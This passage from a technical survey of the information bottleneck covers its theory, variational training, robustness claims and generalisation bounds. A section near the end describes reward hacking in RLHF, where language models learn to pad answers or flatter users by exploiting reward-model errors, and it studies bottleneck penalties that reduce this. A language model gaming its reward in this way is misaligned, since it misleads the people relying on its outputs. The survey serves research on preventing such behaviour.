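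On a finite training set the complexity is finite but piecewise constant. Suppose the training inputs are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The sigmoid unit gives each a different output for any nonzero w, so the complexity is always 2 bits. A step unit, which outputs 1 if the input exceeds a threshold t, has a complexity of 1 bit for t between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.81 bits for t between 0.6 and 0.8. The relevant information also changes only in jumps. Gradient descent relies on small changes of the weights that improve the objective, and here almost no small change has any effect.

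We also learn little about real networks from their measured complexity. A network that gives each of 50,000 distinct training images its own output has a complexity of 15.6 bits on that sample, whether it classifies well or badly. Other finite values depend on how researchers round the outputs or add noise when measuring, and this dependence is one source of the dispute over compression during ordinary training.

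### Usable and scrambled codes

Even where both terms are finite, they do not measure how the information is arranged. Renaming the values of Z does not change mutual information, so any reversible scrambling of the representation leaves the objective unchanged.

In the noiseless version of the running example, suppose code A writes the four bits as a binary number from 0 to 15, with the relevant bit first. The label is then 1 for the numbers 8 to 15, and a threshold at 7.5 classifies every input correctly. Code B puts the relevant bit last, so the label is 1 for odd numbers, and a single threshold classifies at most 9 of the 16 inputs correctly. Both codes still have a complexity of 4 bits and 1 bit of relevant information.

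Amjad and Geiger give a similar example for robustness. Inputs of class 0 have a first feature between 0 and 0.5 and a second feature close to 0. Inputs of class 1 have a first feature close to 0 and a second feature between 0.5 and 1. A network that outputs the sum of the features and one that outputs only the second feature have the same objective value. But a threshold on the sum has practically no margin, so a slight disturbance can push an input across it, whereas the second feature leaves a gap of almost 0.5 between the classes. Amjad and Geiger conclude that the bottleneck captures informativeness and compression but not other desirable properties of a representation, namely simple decisions and robustness.

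### Adding noise

Adding noise to the representation keeps its complexity finite, because the output no longer determines X exactly. With suitable noise, such as Gaussian noise, both terms also change smoothly with the weights, even on a finite training set. Most methods for training networks on the trade-off therefore use noisy encoders.

Noise also makes the code's arrangement matter. Suppose that each number in codes A and B increases by 1 with probability one half. In code A, the only ambiguous output is 8, which can come from 7 or 8, and the code keeps 15/16 of a bit of relevant information. In code B, every output from 1 to 15 can come from both classes, and the code keeps only 1/16 of a bit. The two complexities are still equal, so code A now scores better on the objective. A network could counteract the noise by spreading its outputs further apart, but this would raise its complexity.

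Amjad and Geiger also consider measuring information after a decision rule, such as a threshold at 7.5. This also makes the terms finite and favours code A, which keeps 1 bit while code B keeps none. However, the objective remains piecewise constant on finite data and does not reward a wide margin. They argue that when networks trained on bottleneck objectives do well, at least part of their success comes from such modifications and not from the principle. This seems right for deterministic networks, where the unmodified objective could not have guided training.

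The caveats about noiseless labels hold for every encoder, noisy or not. Kolchinsky and colleagues used a noisy bottleneck in their MNIST network and still found only three kinds of solution.

### Penalising entropy

The deterministic bottleneck, which penalises H(Z) instead of I(X;Z), comes from Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*. They wanted to limit the cost of storing the representation. The two penalties differ by H(Z|X), the randomness of the encoder, for which the ordinary bottleneck makes no charge. To find the best encoder, Strouse and Schwab reduce the credit for randomness gradually to zero. In the limit, each input receives the single code that maximises

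ln p(z) − KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))/β.

The first term favours codes that many inputs already use, and the second favours codes with the right prediction.

Penalizing the entropy H(Z) rules out encoders that reveal the label at random. An encoder that sends a noiseless one-bit label half the time and a blank otherwise has an entropy of 1.5 bits but yields only 0.5 bits of relevant information, while one that copies the label has an entropy of 1 bit and yields 1 bit. But Kolchinsky and colleagues show that every β between 0 and 1 still selects a copy of the label, and that at β = 1 all groupings of classes still tie. Squaring H(Z) lets one choose between coarser and finer groupings, but grouping collies with teapots still scores as well as grouping them with retrievers.

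The entropy penalty doesn't help deterministic networks either. In these networks H(Z|X) = 0, so H(Z) equals I(X;Z), and the penalty is again infinite or piecewise constant. Strouse and Schwab restrict their method to discrete codes. For continuous codes, differential entropy can fall to minus infinity, and the best encoder would map every input to the same value at every β. *Deep Deterministic Information Bottleneck with Matrix-based Entropy Functional* (2021) uses a different method despite its name. It adds a differentiable estimate of I(X;Z) to the cross-entropy, based on another kind of entropy and computed from small batches of examples.

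### Counting only the information a decoder can use

Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, trace the problems to the fact that mutual information assumes an ideal decoder. They fix a family V of decoders, such as all networks of a certain architecture, and define the usable information about the label as

I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − min over f in V of E[−log f(y|z)],

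where f(y|z) is the probability that the decoder f assigns to the correct label. If V consists of single sigmoid units, code A contains 1 bit of usable information and code B less than 0.01 bits.

They change the complexity term similarly. If the inputs of one class are given arbitrary labels, usable information measures how well a decoder in V can predict those labels from Z. The new term averages this over all classes and all such labellings. In code A, for example, a sigmoid unit can separate the numbers 8 to 11 from 12 to 15, although both groups belong to class 1. The term is zero if no decoder in V can tell inputs of the same class apart. A decoder that fits the training set must then also do well on new data, because it cannot treat training and test examples of a class differently. Dubois and colleagues prove, for noiseless labels, that if a representation has this property and retains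 as much usable information about the label as possible, every decoder in V with the lowest training loss achieves the best possible expected test loss.

In practice, a few extra decoders are attached to the encoder, each trained to predict one fixed, arbitrary labelling within each class. The encoder is trained to make these decoders inaccurate while keeping the main decoder accurate.

In their main experiment, they searched for the worst decoder that a representation allows. They trained an encoder with about 21 million weights on CIFAR-10, froze it, and then trained a new decoder to do well on the training set and badly on the test set. They avoided anything else that might reduce overfitting, such as a large learning rate. The table gives the test cross-entropy for this worst decoder and for the average case, compared with 2.30 for uniform guessing.

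| How the encoder was trained | Worst decoder | Average decoder |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Weight decay | 10.25 | 4.96 |
| Noisy representation, no penalty | 8.61 | 4.34 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Variational bottleneck | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| Decodable bottleneck, larger family in the penalty | 1.94 | 1.74 |
| Decodable bottleneck, smaller family in the penalty | 1.54 | 1.47 |
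| Decodable bottleneck, matching family | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Adding noise alone had little effect, but penalising information made a large difference. In theory, a larger family in the penalty should work as well as the matching one, but its usable information is harder to estimate from a sample, which may explain why it did worse. As β grew, the gap between training and test performance shrank steadily. Beyond β = 10, the encoder's loss of information about the labels outweighed this gain. When Dubois and colleagues overlaid irrelevant MNIST digits on the images, a larger β also made the digits harder to decode.

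The design favours the method because it uses a decoder chosen for its poor test performance, which few people would do in practice. In standard training, the decodable bottleneck did slightly worse than dropout. Dubois and colleagues also measured the new complexity term in 562 convolutional networks trained in the ordinary way to nearly the same low training loss. Its rank correlation with the generalisation gap in accuracy was 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the sharpness of the minimum, the best of the four older measures tested. An earlier study had reported 0.48 for sharpness, so the advantage is modest. The advantage was clearer for the gap in cross-entropy, where the correlation was 0.50 for the new term and 0.36 for the best older measure.

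The decodable bottleneck thus handles infinite complexity and scrambled codes, and we can estimate its terms from a sample with guarantees if V is not too rich. But it requires knowing the decoder family in advance and training an encoder against opponents, which can be unstable. It still does not account for similarity between classes. Its guarantee also requires the complexity term to be exactly zero and the labels to be noiseless, which excludes the original noisy-bit example.

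## Training a network on the trade-off

The alternating algorithm needs a table with the probability of every pair of input and label, which is impossible to build for images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible inputs. Text has the same problem because the number of possible passages grows exponentially with their length.

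A neural network can serve as the encoder, because it computes p(z|x) for any single input in one pass. But complexity also depends on p(z), and H(Y|Z) depends on p(y|z). As the self-consistent equations show, both distributions are averages over every possible input, weighted by unknown probabilities. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced p(y|z) and p(z) with distributions that can be computed, and showed that the result bounds the Lagrangian. Two other groups independently derived similar bounds at about the same time.

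### Two bounds that a network can compute

In place of p(y|z), Alemi and colleagues use a second network, the decoder, which outputs a probability q(y|z) for each label. Its cross-entropy is

E[−log q(y|z)] = H(Y|Z) + E[KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z))].

A divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|Z). Training the decoder narrows the gap between the two, which closes when the decoder's probabilities are right for every code. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) derives the same gap for networks that predict through human-readable concepts.

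In place of p(z) they use a reference distribution r(z), usually a standard normal distribution for each coordinate of the code. For any input and code,

log[p(z|x)/r(z)] = log[p(z|x)/p(z)] + log[p(z)/r(z)].

Averaging both sides gives the identity that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*:

E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))] = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z)‖r(z)).

The left-hand side is therefore at least the complexity. It equals the complexity when the codes of all inputs, taken together, follow the reference distribution. The variational information bottleneck minimises the sum

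E[−log q(y|z)] + β E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))].

In the noisy-bit example, the gaps can make the optimal encoder score worse than one that ignores its input. At β = 0.552 the best encoder copies the first bit and flips it one time in ten, for an objective of 0.973 bits. If the decoder gives the matching label a probability of 0.9 instead of the correct 0.82, the cross-entropy rises from 0.680 to 0.723 bits. If the reference distribution also gives the two equally common codes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty rises from 0.531 to 0.657 bits. With the penalty weighted by β, the total is now 1.085 bits, compared with 1 bit for an encoder that ignores its input.

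Averages over the training set also replace averages over p(x,y), which is unknown. The sum is then an upper bound on the Lagrangian for the training set, not for the population the examples came from. A network that memorises the training labels can still make the first term tiny.

### One training step

The encoder of Alemi and colleagues outputs two numbers for each of the K coordinates of the code, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. One step of training on an image x with label y goes as follows:

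1. The encoder computes μ and σ for every coordinate.
2. A random number generator draws ε from a standard normal distribution, separately for each coordinate, and the code is z = μ + σε.
3. The decoder turns z into label probabilities. The first part of the loss is −ln q(y|z).
4. The second part is β times the divergence between the encoder's distribution for this image and the reference distribution.
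5. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in both networks, and the optimiser moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

In practice each step averages the loss over a small batch of images.

Step 2 uses the reparameterisation trick. It first draws ε from a distribution that does not depend on the network, which makes z an ordinary function of μ and σ, with derivative 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ. Drawing z directly from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ would stop backpropagation, because a random draw has no derivative with respect to the distribution's parameters. The gradient from a single draw is noisy but correct on average.

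The penalty needs no draws, because the divergence of one normal distribution from another has an exact formula. Against a standard normal, each coordinate contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

For a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats. The nonzero mean contributes 0.5 nats and the narrow spread 0.318. The penalty is zero only at μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the code is pure noise.

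Suppose a single coordinate has mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.5, the noise draw is ε = 0.4, and the decoder gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2z)). The code is then z = μ + σε = 1.2, the correct label gets a probability of 0.917, and the cross-entropy is 0.087 nats. The derivative of the cross-entropy is −0.166 with respect to μ and −0.067 with respect to σ. The corresponding derivatives of the penalty are μ = 1 and σ − 1/σ = −1.5. At β = 0.1, the totals are −0.066 and −0.217, so a gradient descent step increases both μ and σ. The two parts of the loss oppose each other on the mean, which moves a little further from zero because better prediction outweighs the penalty there. Wider noise also helps the prediction for this draw, but it hurts when averaged over draws, which eventually stops σ from growing.

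### The first experiments

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST. Their encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and a code of 256 coordinates, and the decoder was a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. They compared it with an ordinary network trained with several standard remedies for overfitting, including the confidence penalty, which discourages very certain predictions, and label smoothing, which trains the network on slightly softened labels. Pereyra and colleagues, who introduced the confidence penalty, had reported their own figures for the same task.

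| Method | Test error, Alemi and colleagues | Test error, Pereyra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 1.38% | – |
| Dropout | 1.34% | 1.40% |
| Confidence penalty | 1.36% | 1.17% |
| Label smoothing | 1.40% | 1.23% |
| Variational bottleneck, β = 0.001 | 1.13% | – |

On 10,000 test images, the network trained with the penalty misclassified 25 fewer than the unregularised network and four fewer than the best competing method. Alemi and colleagues concluded only that the penalty works as a decent regulariser, and did not present the result as state of the art.

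In the sweep over β, the encoder shrank its noise almost to zero at very small values, and the test error exceeded the training error, a sign of overfitting. As β fell and complexity rose, the relevant information kept growing on the training set but not always on the test set. The best results came with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the penalty held the complexity to roughly 10 to 100 bits per image. Above about 0.01 the error rose sharply. Alemi and colleagues explain that the code then held less than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, too little to tell ten digits apart.

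For labels as clean as MNIST's, the exact objective would keep all ten classes apart at nearly any β below 1. The failure near 0.01 must therefore come from the bound, the form of the encoder or the training. The failure point also depended on the network's design, since networks with a two-coordinate code whose noise could be correlated still classified well at β = 0.1.

Alemi and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet, starting from the 1,536 features that a pretrained network computes for each image. With β = 0.01, accuracy was 80.12 per cent at a complexity of about 45 bits. With β = 0, it was 78.87 per cent at more than 10,000 bits, and a version without noise reached 78.75 per cent. The pretrained network itself scored 80.4 per cent, so the penalty improved the accuracy of the layers they had added but did not raise it above the original network's.

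### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Alemi and colleagues expected the bottleneck to help, because the noise in the code should mask a small disturbance. They tested two attacks. The fast gradient sign attack moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss, while Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack searches for the smallest alteration that works. Under the second attack, the ordinary network and the one with dropout classified none of the altered MNIST digits correctly, while bottleneck networks did much better over a broad range of β. On ImageNet, attacks meant to get images labelled "soccer ball" succeeded every time with the ordinary networks and in 17 of 30 cases with the bottleneck network, which gave a different wrong label in the other 13.

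These results have not held up well. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, including Alemi, retested the method in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021). They again found large gains against the fast gradient sign attack, but some were implausibly large. If an attacker can change each pixel by half its range, every image can be turned uniform grey, and no classifier should do better than guessing. The bottleneck networks did do better, so the attack must have missed changes that would have fooled them.

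Korshunova and colleagues then used an attack that takes 40 small steps from each of many random starting points. With enough restarts, the bottleneck networks' accuracy on MNIST fell to zero. They attribute the earlier gains to gradient obfuscation, where the gradient of the loss is a poor guide to successful alterations even though they exist nearby.

Korshunova and colleagues also built a toy problem with two features. The sign of the first always matches the label, and its size ranges up to 10. The sign of the second matches the label nine times in ten, and its size never exceeds 1. The exact objective would keep one bit about the first feature and nothing else. The trained bottleneck classifier also used the second feature, so an attacker could fool it by shifting that feature by 1. They could not say whether this was caused by the training, the approximation or the competing terms of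 the objective.

*Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) reports that a tighter bound makes classifiers significantly more robust. Any claim of improved robustness now needs the checks that Korshunova and colleagues recommend.

### Information dropout

Ordinary dropout switches units off with the same probability for every input. In *Information Dropout* (Achille and Soatto, 2016), each unit's output is multiplied by a random factor, and the network computes the spread of that factor from the input. The network can therefore add a lot of noise where an image is cluttered and little where the detail matters. The loss has the same form as before, cross-entropy plus β times a divergence from a reference distribution. Ordinary dropout is the special case in which the factor is either 0 or 1.

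Achille and Soatto found that the method generalised at least as well as ordinary dropout, with the clearest advantage in small networks. This makes sense because a small network has little spare capacity, and dropout with a fixed rate discards signals regardless of whether they are useful.

They also explain a side effect of a common shortcut. Practitioners usually choose a reference distribution whose coordinates are independent, because it is easy to compute with. If training also fits the distribution of each coordinate, the penalty becomes

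I(X;Z) + TC(Z), where TC(Z) = Σ H(z_j) − H(Z).

TC is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the coordinates of the code are independent. A code that stores the first bit of the noisy-bit example twice has a complexity of 1 bit and a total correlation of 1 bit, so the shortcut penalty is 2 bits. The duplicate does not change the exact Lagrangian. The shortcut therefore favours codes whose coordinates describe separate things, which many researchers want anyway.

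### The conditional entropy bottleneck

Fischer changed the penalty instead of the noise. His conditional entropy bottleneck penalises only the information about the input that the label does not account for:

H(Y|Z) + c I(X;Z|Y), where I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

Substituting the second expression into the first shows that this is the ordinary Lagrangian with β = c/(1 + c), up to a constant and a rescaling. Setting c = 1 gives β = 0.5, and every positive c gives a β below 1, which excludes the values at which no data are learnable. Fischer reports his settings as ρ = −ln c, so the values of β below are converted from ρ.

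Since the exact objectives are equivalent, any practical difference comes from the bound. Fischer replaces the single reference distribution r(z) with a separate one for each label, b(z|y), which he calls the backward encoder. The penalty is then

E[KL(p(z|x)‖b(z|y))] = I(X;Z|Y) + E[KL(p(z|y)‖b(z|y))].

Suppose two classes are equally common, and the encoder maps every image of one class to a normal distribution around +μ and every image of the other to one around −μ, with the means three standard deviations from zero. The code contains 0.69 nats of information about the input, all of it about the label. The penalty measured against a standard normal is at least 1.15 nats, even with the best choice of scale, because a single normal distribution cannot match two separate clusters. With one reference distribution per class, each reference can match the encoder's distribution for that class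 exactly, which reduces the penalty to zero.

Fischer compared the two methods on Fashion MNIST, which contains small images of clothing in ten classes. He trained 60 networks that differed only in the objective and in β. Both methods had higher test accuracy than a network without noise, and the conditional version was more accurate than the variational bottleneck at every setting. At each β, the two methods retained nearly the same amount of information. At β = 0.5 this was about ln 10 = 2.3 nats, which is just enough to identify the class. Compressing further, at β = 0.73, reduced accuracy sharply.

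The penalty can also flag unfamiliar inputs, since their codes tend to fit the reference distribution badly. Fischer tested his clothing classifiers on handwritten digits, setting the detection threshold to accept 95 per cent of real clothing images. A threshold on the ordinary network's uncertainty wrongly accepted 59 per cent of the digits, compared with 0.1 per cent for the conditional bottleneck at β = 0.5.

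He then replaced the labels with random ones. Ordinary networks began to memorise them after about 40 passes through the data. Networks with either penalty had learned nothing after 100 passes, unless β was below about 0.0025. This is the most direct evidence so far that the penalty can block memorisation. The exact Lagrangian does not explain the result, because it favours memorising distinct images at every β below 1. The networks' failure to memorise must therefore have come from the noise, the restricted form of the encoder and the course of training.

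On CIFAR-10, Fischer trained three large networks at β = 0.5 and three at β = 0.007. The most accurate network at each setting scored 97.51 and 97.06 per cent respectively, and 93.6 and 91.9 per cent on a newer test set for the same classes. He also reported that the more compressed network withstood most attacks better than one trained specifically on adversarial examples. Korshunova and colleagues tested smaller networks of this kind on CIFAR-10 with a stronger combination of attacks. Networks without a penalty scored zero. Scores for networks trained with the conditional bottleneck varied widely between random starts, and the best network they describe reached 15.8 per cent. Some robustness may be real, but far less than the weaker attacks had suggested.

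### Collapse and lost features

If β is too high, or training starts badly, the encoder can produce the reference distribution for every input. The penalty is then zero and the code is noise. The decoder learns to ignore the code, after which the cross-entropy gives the encoder no gradient and the penalty alone keeps its output at the reference distribution. Starting with a small β and raising it slowly, as Wu and colleagues did on CIFAR-10, helps avoid this.

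Most research on such collapse concerns variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Their usual objective is the variational bottleneck with the input as the target and β = 1. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in one convolutional model the penalty falls to zero at a β of about 22. The critical value can exceed 1 because the decoder assumes a fixed amount of noise in the reconstruction. Multiplying β by ten has the same effect on collapse as multiplying the variance of that noise by ten, so 22 means little outside that model.

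Individual coordinates can collapse while the rest keep working. According to *λ-VAE* (2026), this happens when the noise in a coordinate is large compared with its signal, because losing the coordinate then does not make the decoder perform worse. Such a collapse is often harmless. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits carry no information, so coordinates that encode them should disappear.

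Losing a coordinate is a drawback when it held something useful. The exact Lagrangian already drops any feature that yields too little relevant information per bit, such as the even-or-odd bit in Nikolaou's task. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation*, argue that this harms predictions when data are scarce, because faint but real signals look much like noise and the penalty applies equally to both. They add a second encoder for whatever the first leaves out, train the two to be statistically independent, and pass the leftovers to another pair of encoders to search again. In predicting the properties of composite cement, their model explained 89.7 per cent of the variance for formulations outside its training data.

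Zhang, Li and colleagues raise the related objection that a single penalty limits the total information in the code, but two encoders with the same total can divide it differently between the class and irrelevant variation within the class. They keep the usual penalty with a weight a and add one on I(X;Z|C) with a weight b, where C is the label or a coarser grouping of labels. Their clearest gains came in classification with little training data, including medical images. When C is the label itself, the two exact penalties are equivalent to a single one with β = (a + b)/(1 + b), so the benefit must come from how the penalties are approximated, for instance from a reference distribution that gives each class its own region of the code.

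### Concept bottlenecks and reward models

Recent applications use the penalty mostly to remove misleading information and less to raise accuracy on a standard test. One example is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Users can inspect and correct the concepts. But the concept scores often also encode other details of the image, which help the classifier but make the explanation misleading.

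Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalised the mutual information between the image and the concept scores. They tried two versions, one that rewrites the penalty in terms of entropies and one that estimates the mutual information from data. The table gives the class accuracy for one common design, in which the model learns to predict concepts and classes together.

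| Images | No penalty | Entropy version | Estimated version | Classifier without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 91.9% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Objects (aPY) | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% |

On aPY, the penalty closed most of the gap to a classifier without concepts. Galliamov and colleagues write that the penalised models consistently outperform the originals, but their results for AwA2 are mixed. With a different training method, accuracy on AwA2 fell from 83.6 per cent to 82.3 or 83.4, and in most designs concept predictions became slightly less accurate.

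Reward models are a harder test. To train a language model on human preferences, developers collect pairs of responses and ask people which they prefer. A reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. If the reward model has learned that people tend to prefer longer answers, the language model may learn to pad its answers. This is reward hacking, a form of overfitting in which training the language model actively exploits the reward model's errors.

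Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, introduce InfoRM, which puts a variational bottleneck between the language model that reads the response and the small network that scores it. The stated objective penalises I(X;Z|Y), as Fischer's does, but they use a single standard normal as the reference distribution, so they actually bound the larger quantity I(X;Z). They trained reward models on one collection of preferences and measured how often each model ranked a pair correctly, both on held-out pairs from that collection and on RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources.

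| Language model | RewardBench, standard / InfoRM | Held-out helpfulness pairs, standard / InfoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9% / 68.7% | 73.6% / 73.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9% / 71.2% | 73.4% / 73.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% / 72.1% | 73.7% / 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% / 78.5% | 74.7% / 74.4% |

The penalty helped on unfamiliar data, though less for the models that were already better, and made almost no difference on familiar data. Miao and colleagues then trained language models against each reward model and had GPT-4 compare the responses. For Llama2-7B, the version trained with InfoRM won 58.5 per cent of the comparisons on helpfulness prompts, lost 13.9 per cent and tied the rest.

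The standard remedy for reward hacking is to penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point. InfoRM still did better on helpfulness than a standard reward model with that penalty, but on prompts about harmful requests the Qwen version won only 29.7 per cent of comparisons and lost 37.8 per cent. Some reward hacking remained on these prompts. Miao and colleagues found that the hacked responses lay far from ordinary ones in the space of codes, and a second penalty on that distance reduced the hacking.

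In an independent test, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) used InfoRM with its recommended settings, a code of 128 coordinates and a β of 0.1, to train a language model on mathematics. Accuracy collapsed as the model increasingly broke off its solutions or left out the final answer in the required format. This may have happened because the bottleneck discarded signs of completeness that hardly mattered for the original preferences, but the experiment did not establish this.

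In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias. Response length, for example, is not a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense, because it predicts which response people prefer. Even a minimal representation may therefore have to keep length if it is to keep all the relevant information.

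Li and colleagues instead name the unwanted attribute and penalise only the information about it. A small extra network predicts the attribute, such as which of the two responses is longer, from the reward model's internal representation. The penalty is the average log-probability this network assigns to the true attribute, minus the average it assigns to attributes taken from other examples in the batch. They applied this to length, formatting and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user, and report less bias and better performance of the resulting language models. The penalty is only as reliable as the extra network's predictions, and it can target only biases that someone already suspects.

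## Does a compressed representation generalise better?

In many experiments so far, penalising complexity improved predictions on new data. The usual explanation is that merging inputs leaves fewer distinct cases to learn, so each case has more training examples.

Suppose the training set contains each of the 16 inputs of the noisy-bit example three times, and a learner predicts the majority label for each input. The majority label for a given input is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. On average, the learner gets 9.0 per cent of the training labels wrong and 12.2 per cent of new ones. If it first merges all inputs with the same first bit, it has two groups of 24 examples. The chance of a wrong majority in either group drops below one in a million, and both error rates are 10.0 per cent on average, which is the noise rate. Merging removes the generalisation gap, but it requires knowing beforehand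 that the first bit is the one to keep.

### How well a sample measures relevant information

*Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck* (Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, 2010) gave the first guarantees for finite samples. When p(x,y) is unknown, we can estimate both terms of the Lagrangian from the frequencies in a training set, and the paper's theorems bound the error in these estimates.

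Take an encoder with K codes, chosen before anyone draws the sample, and let there be k labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of I(Z;Y) from n examples is off by at most

(3K + 2) ln n √ln(4/δ) / √(2n) + [(k + 1)(K + 1) − 4] / n nats.

The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula, so a small set of codes makes the estimate reliable even when the inputs are photographs. But the constants are large. For an encoder that copies the first bit in the noisy-bit example, with δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.09 nats at 10,000 examples, which is useless because relevant information about a fair bit cannot exceed 0.69 nats. At a million examples, the bound is 0.16 nats.

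A further theorem holds for all encoders at once, so it also covers an encoder chosen with the help of the sample. Its main term is proportional to

ln n √(K I(X;Z) / n),

so the error grows with the square root of the complexity. This is the formal argument that Shamir and colleagues give for using I(X;Z) as a penalty. However, the theorem bounds the error in measuring I(Z;Y), not the classification error of a trained network. They connect the two only for tasks such as sorting documents by topic, where X is a single word and the classifier sees many words from the same document. If the topics are equally distinct and the codes keep half of the relevant information, a document twice as long gives a similar guarantee. An image classifier gets only one input per decision, so the argument does not carry over.

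Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) point out in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* that the bound's factor of proportionality exceeds 1/p_min, where p_min is the probability of the rarest input. By their simplified version of the bound, measuring the relevant information in the first bit to within 0.1 nats takes more than 50,000 examples, even with only 16 possible inputs. They conclude that the guarantee takes effect only once the sample has covered practically every possible input several times, which never happens with images.

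### One bit for twice the data

A bolder claim followed. Tishby and Zaslavsky started from a version of the 2010 bounds that grows as K/√n and replaced the number of codes K by 2^I(X;Z), which they called the effective description length. In 2019 Shwartz-Ziv and co-authors conjectured a bound on the generalisation gap itself, which Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, state as

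gap ≤ √{[2^I(X;Z) + ln(2/δ)] / 2n}.

Removing one bit of complexity halves the main term, just as doubling n does. *Bounding generalization error with input compression* (2022) sets out the reasoning for two classes:

1. If a learner chooses among M classifiers fixed in advance, the gap is, with high probability, at most about √(ln M / 2n).
2. Nearly all the probability lies on about 2^H(X) typical inputs, which are roughly equally likely.
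3. Each code stands for about 2^H(X|Z) of them, so there are about 2^H(X) / 2^H(X|Z) = 2^I(X;Z) codes in use.
4. A decoder assigns one of two labels to each code, which gives M = 2^(2^I(X;Z)) possible decoders. The logarithm of M is therefore proportional to 2^I(X;Z).

The table shows the conjectured bound for δ = 0.05. A gap in error rates cannot exceed 1, so larger values are uninformative.

| Complexity | Bound, 50,000 examples | Bound, 100,000 examples |
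|---|---|---|
| 9 bits | 0.072 | 0.051 |
| 10 bits | 0.101 | 0.072 |
| 12 bits | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| 15.6 bits | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| 20 bits | 3.24 | 2.29 |

With 50,000 examples, the bound exceeds 1 above about 16.6 bits. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, likewise limits the exponential dependence to complexities below log 2n. Networks that generalise well are often far above this limit. The variational network that Alemi and colleagues trained on ImageNet kept about 45 bits per image, for which the bound on the gap is 3,700.

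Two steps of the derivation are informal even if the encoder is fixed. Step 2 uses the typical set, which is a property of very long sequences, whose entropy grows without limit as they get longer. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show that this property can fail when the entropy stays finite. Their example is a string of 2^30 bits, each of which is 1 with probability 2^(−30). Such a string contains one 1 on average, but 26 per cent of strings contain more. Each additional 1 makes a particular string about a billion times less likely, so the strings are far from equally likely.

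Step 3 counts codes by their information, which ignores rare codes. In another of their examples, the same input appears 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise the input is one of roughly 10^28 equally likely rare ones. The entropy is only 1 bit. Each rare input has an arbitrary but fixed label, and the representation is the input itself. After a million examples, a lookup table makes no training errors, but its output is a guess for practically every later rare input. Its generalisation gap is 0.5 percentage points, while the conjecture allows at most 0.17.

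Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove a corrected version for fixed features with entropy H and two classes. About 2^(6H/ε)/ε² examples guarantee a gap of at most ε, and some distributions require around 2^((H−1)/ε). For H = 2 bits and ε = 0.01, the second figure is 2^100. Lowering H still reduces the number of examples needed exponentially, but the exponent now depends on ε too.

The benefit of compression also depends on the amount of data. *Information Losses in Neural Classifiers from Sampling* (2019) analyses a toy problem with about as much information as MNIST. Older bounds put the best complexity at around 5 bits, even with 10,000 examples. The paper's tighter bounds show a substantial benefit from compression with 2,000 examples, but little or none with 5,000 or 10,000.

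### An encoder that memorises the training set

The more serious objection is that step 4 counts the decoders for one given set of codes, but a network also uses the same examples to learn which inputs share a code.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equally common classes and noiseless labels. Their encoder outputs the recorded label for every input in the training set and, say, 0 for every other input. Like the earlier lookup table, it is sufficient and minimal on the training set, with a complexity of 1 bit. It is wrong on half of all new examples, so the gap is 50 percentage points. Under the conjecture, the gap should be less than one percentage point at that complexity with 50,000 training examples.

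The true complexity is even lower than the complexity we measured on the training set. If the training images are a negligible fraction of all possible images, the encoder outputs 0 almost every time, so I(X;Z), the bottleneck's measure of complexity, is close to zero even though the network has memorised 50,000 labels.

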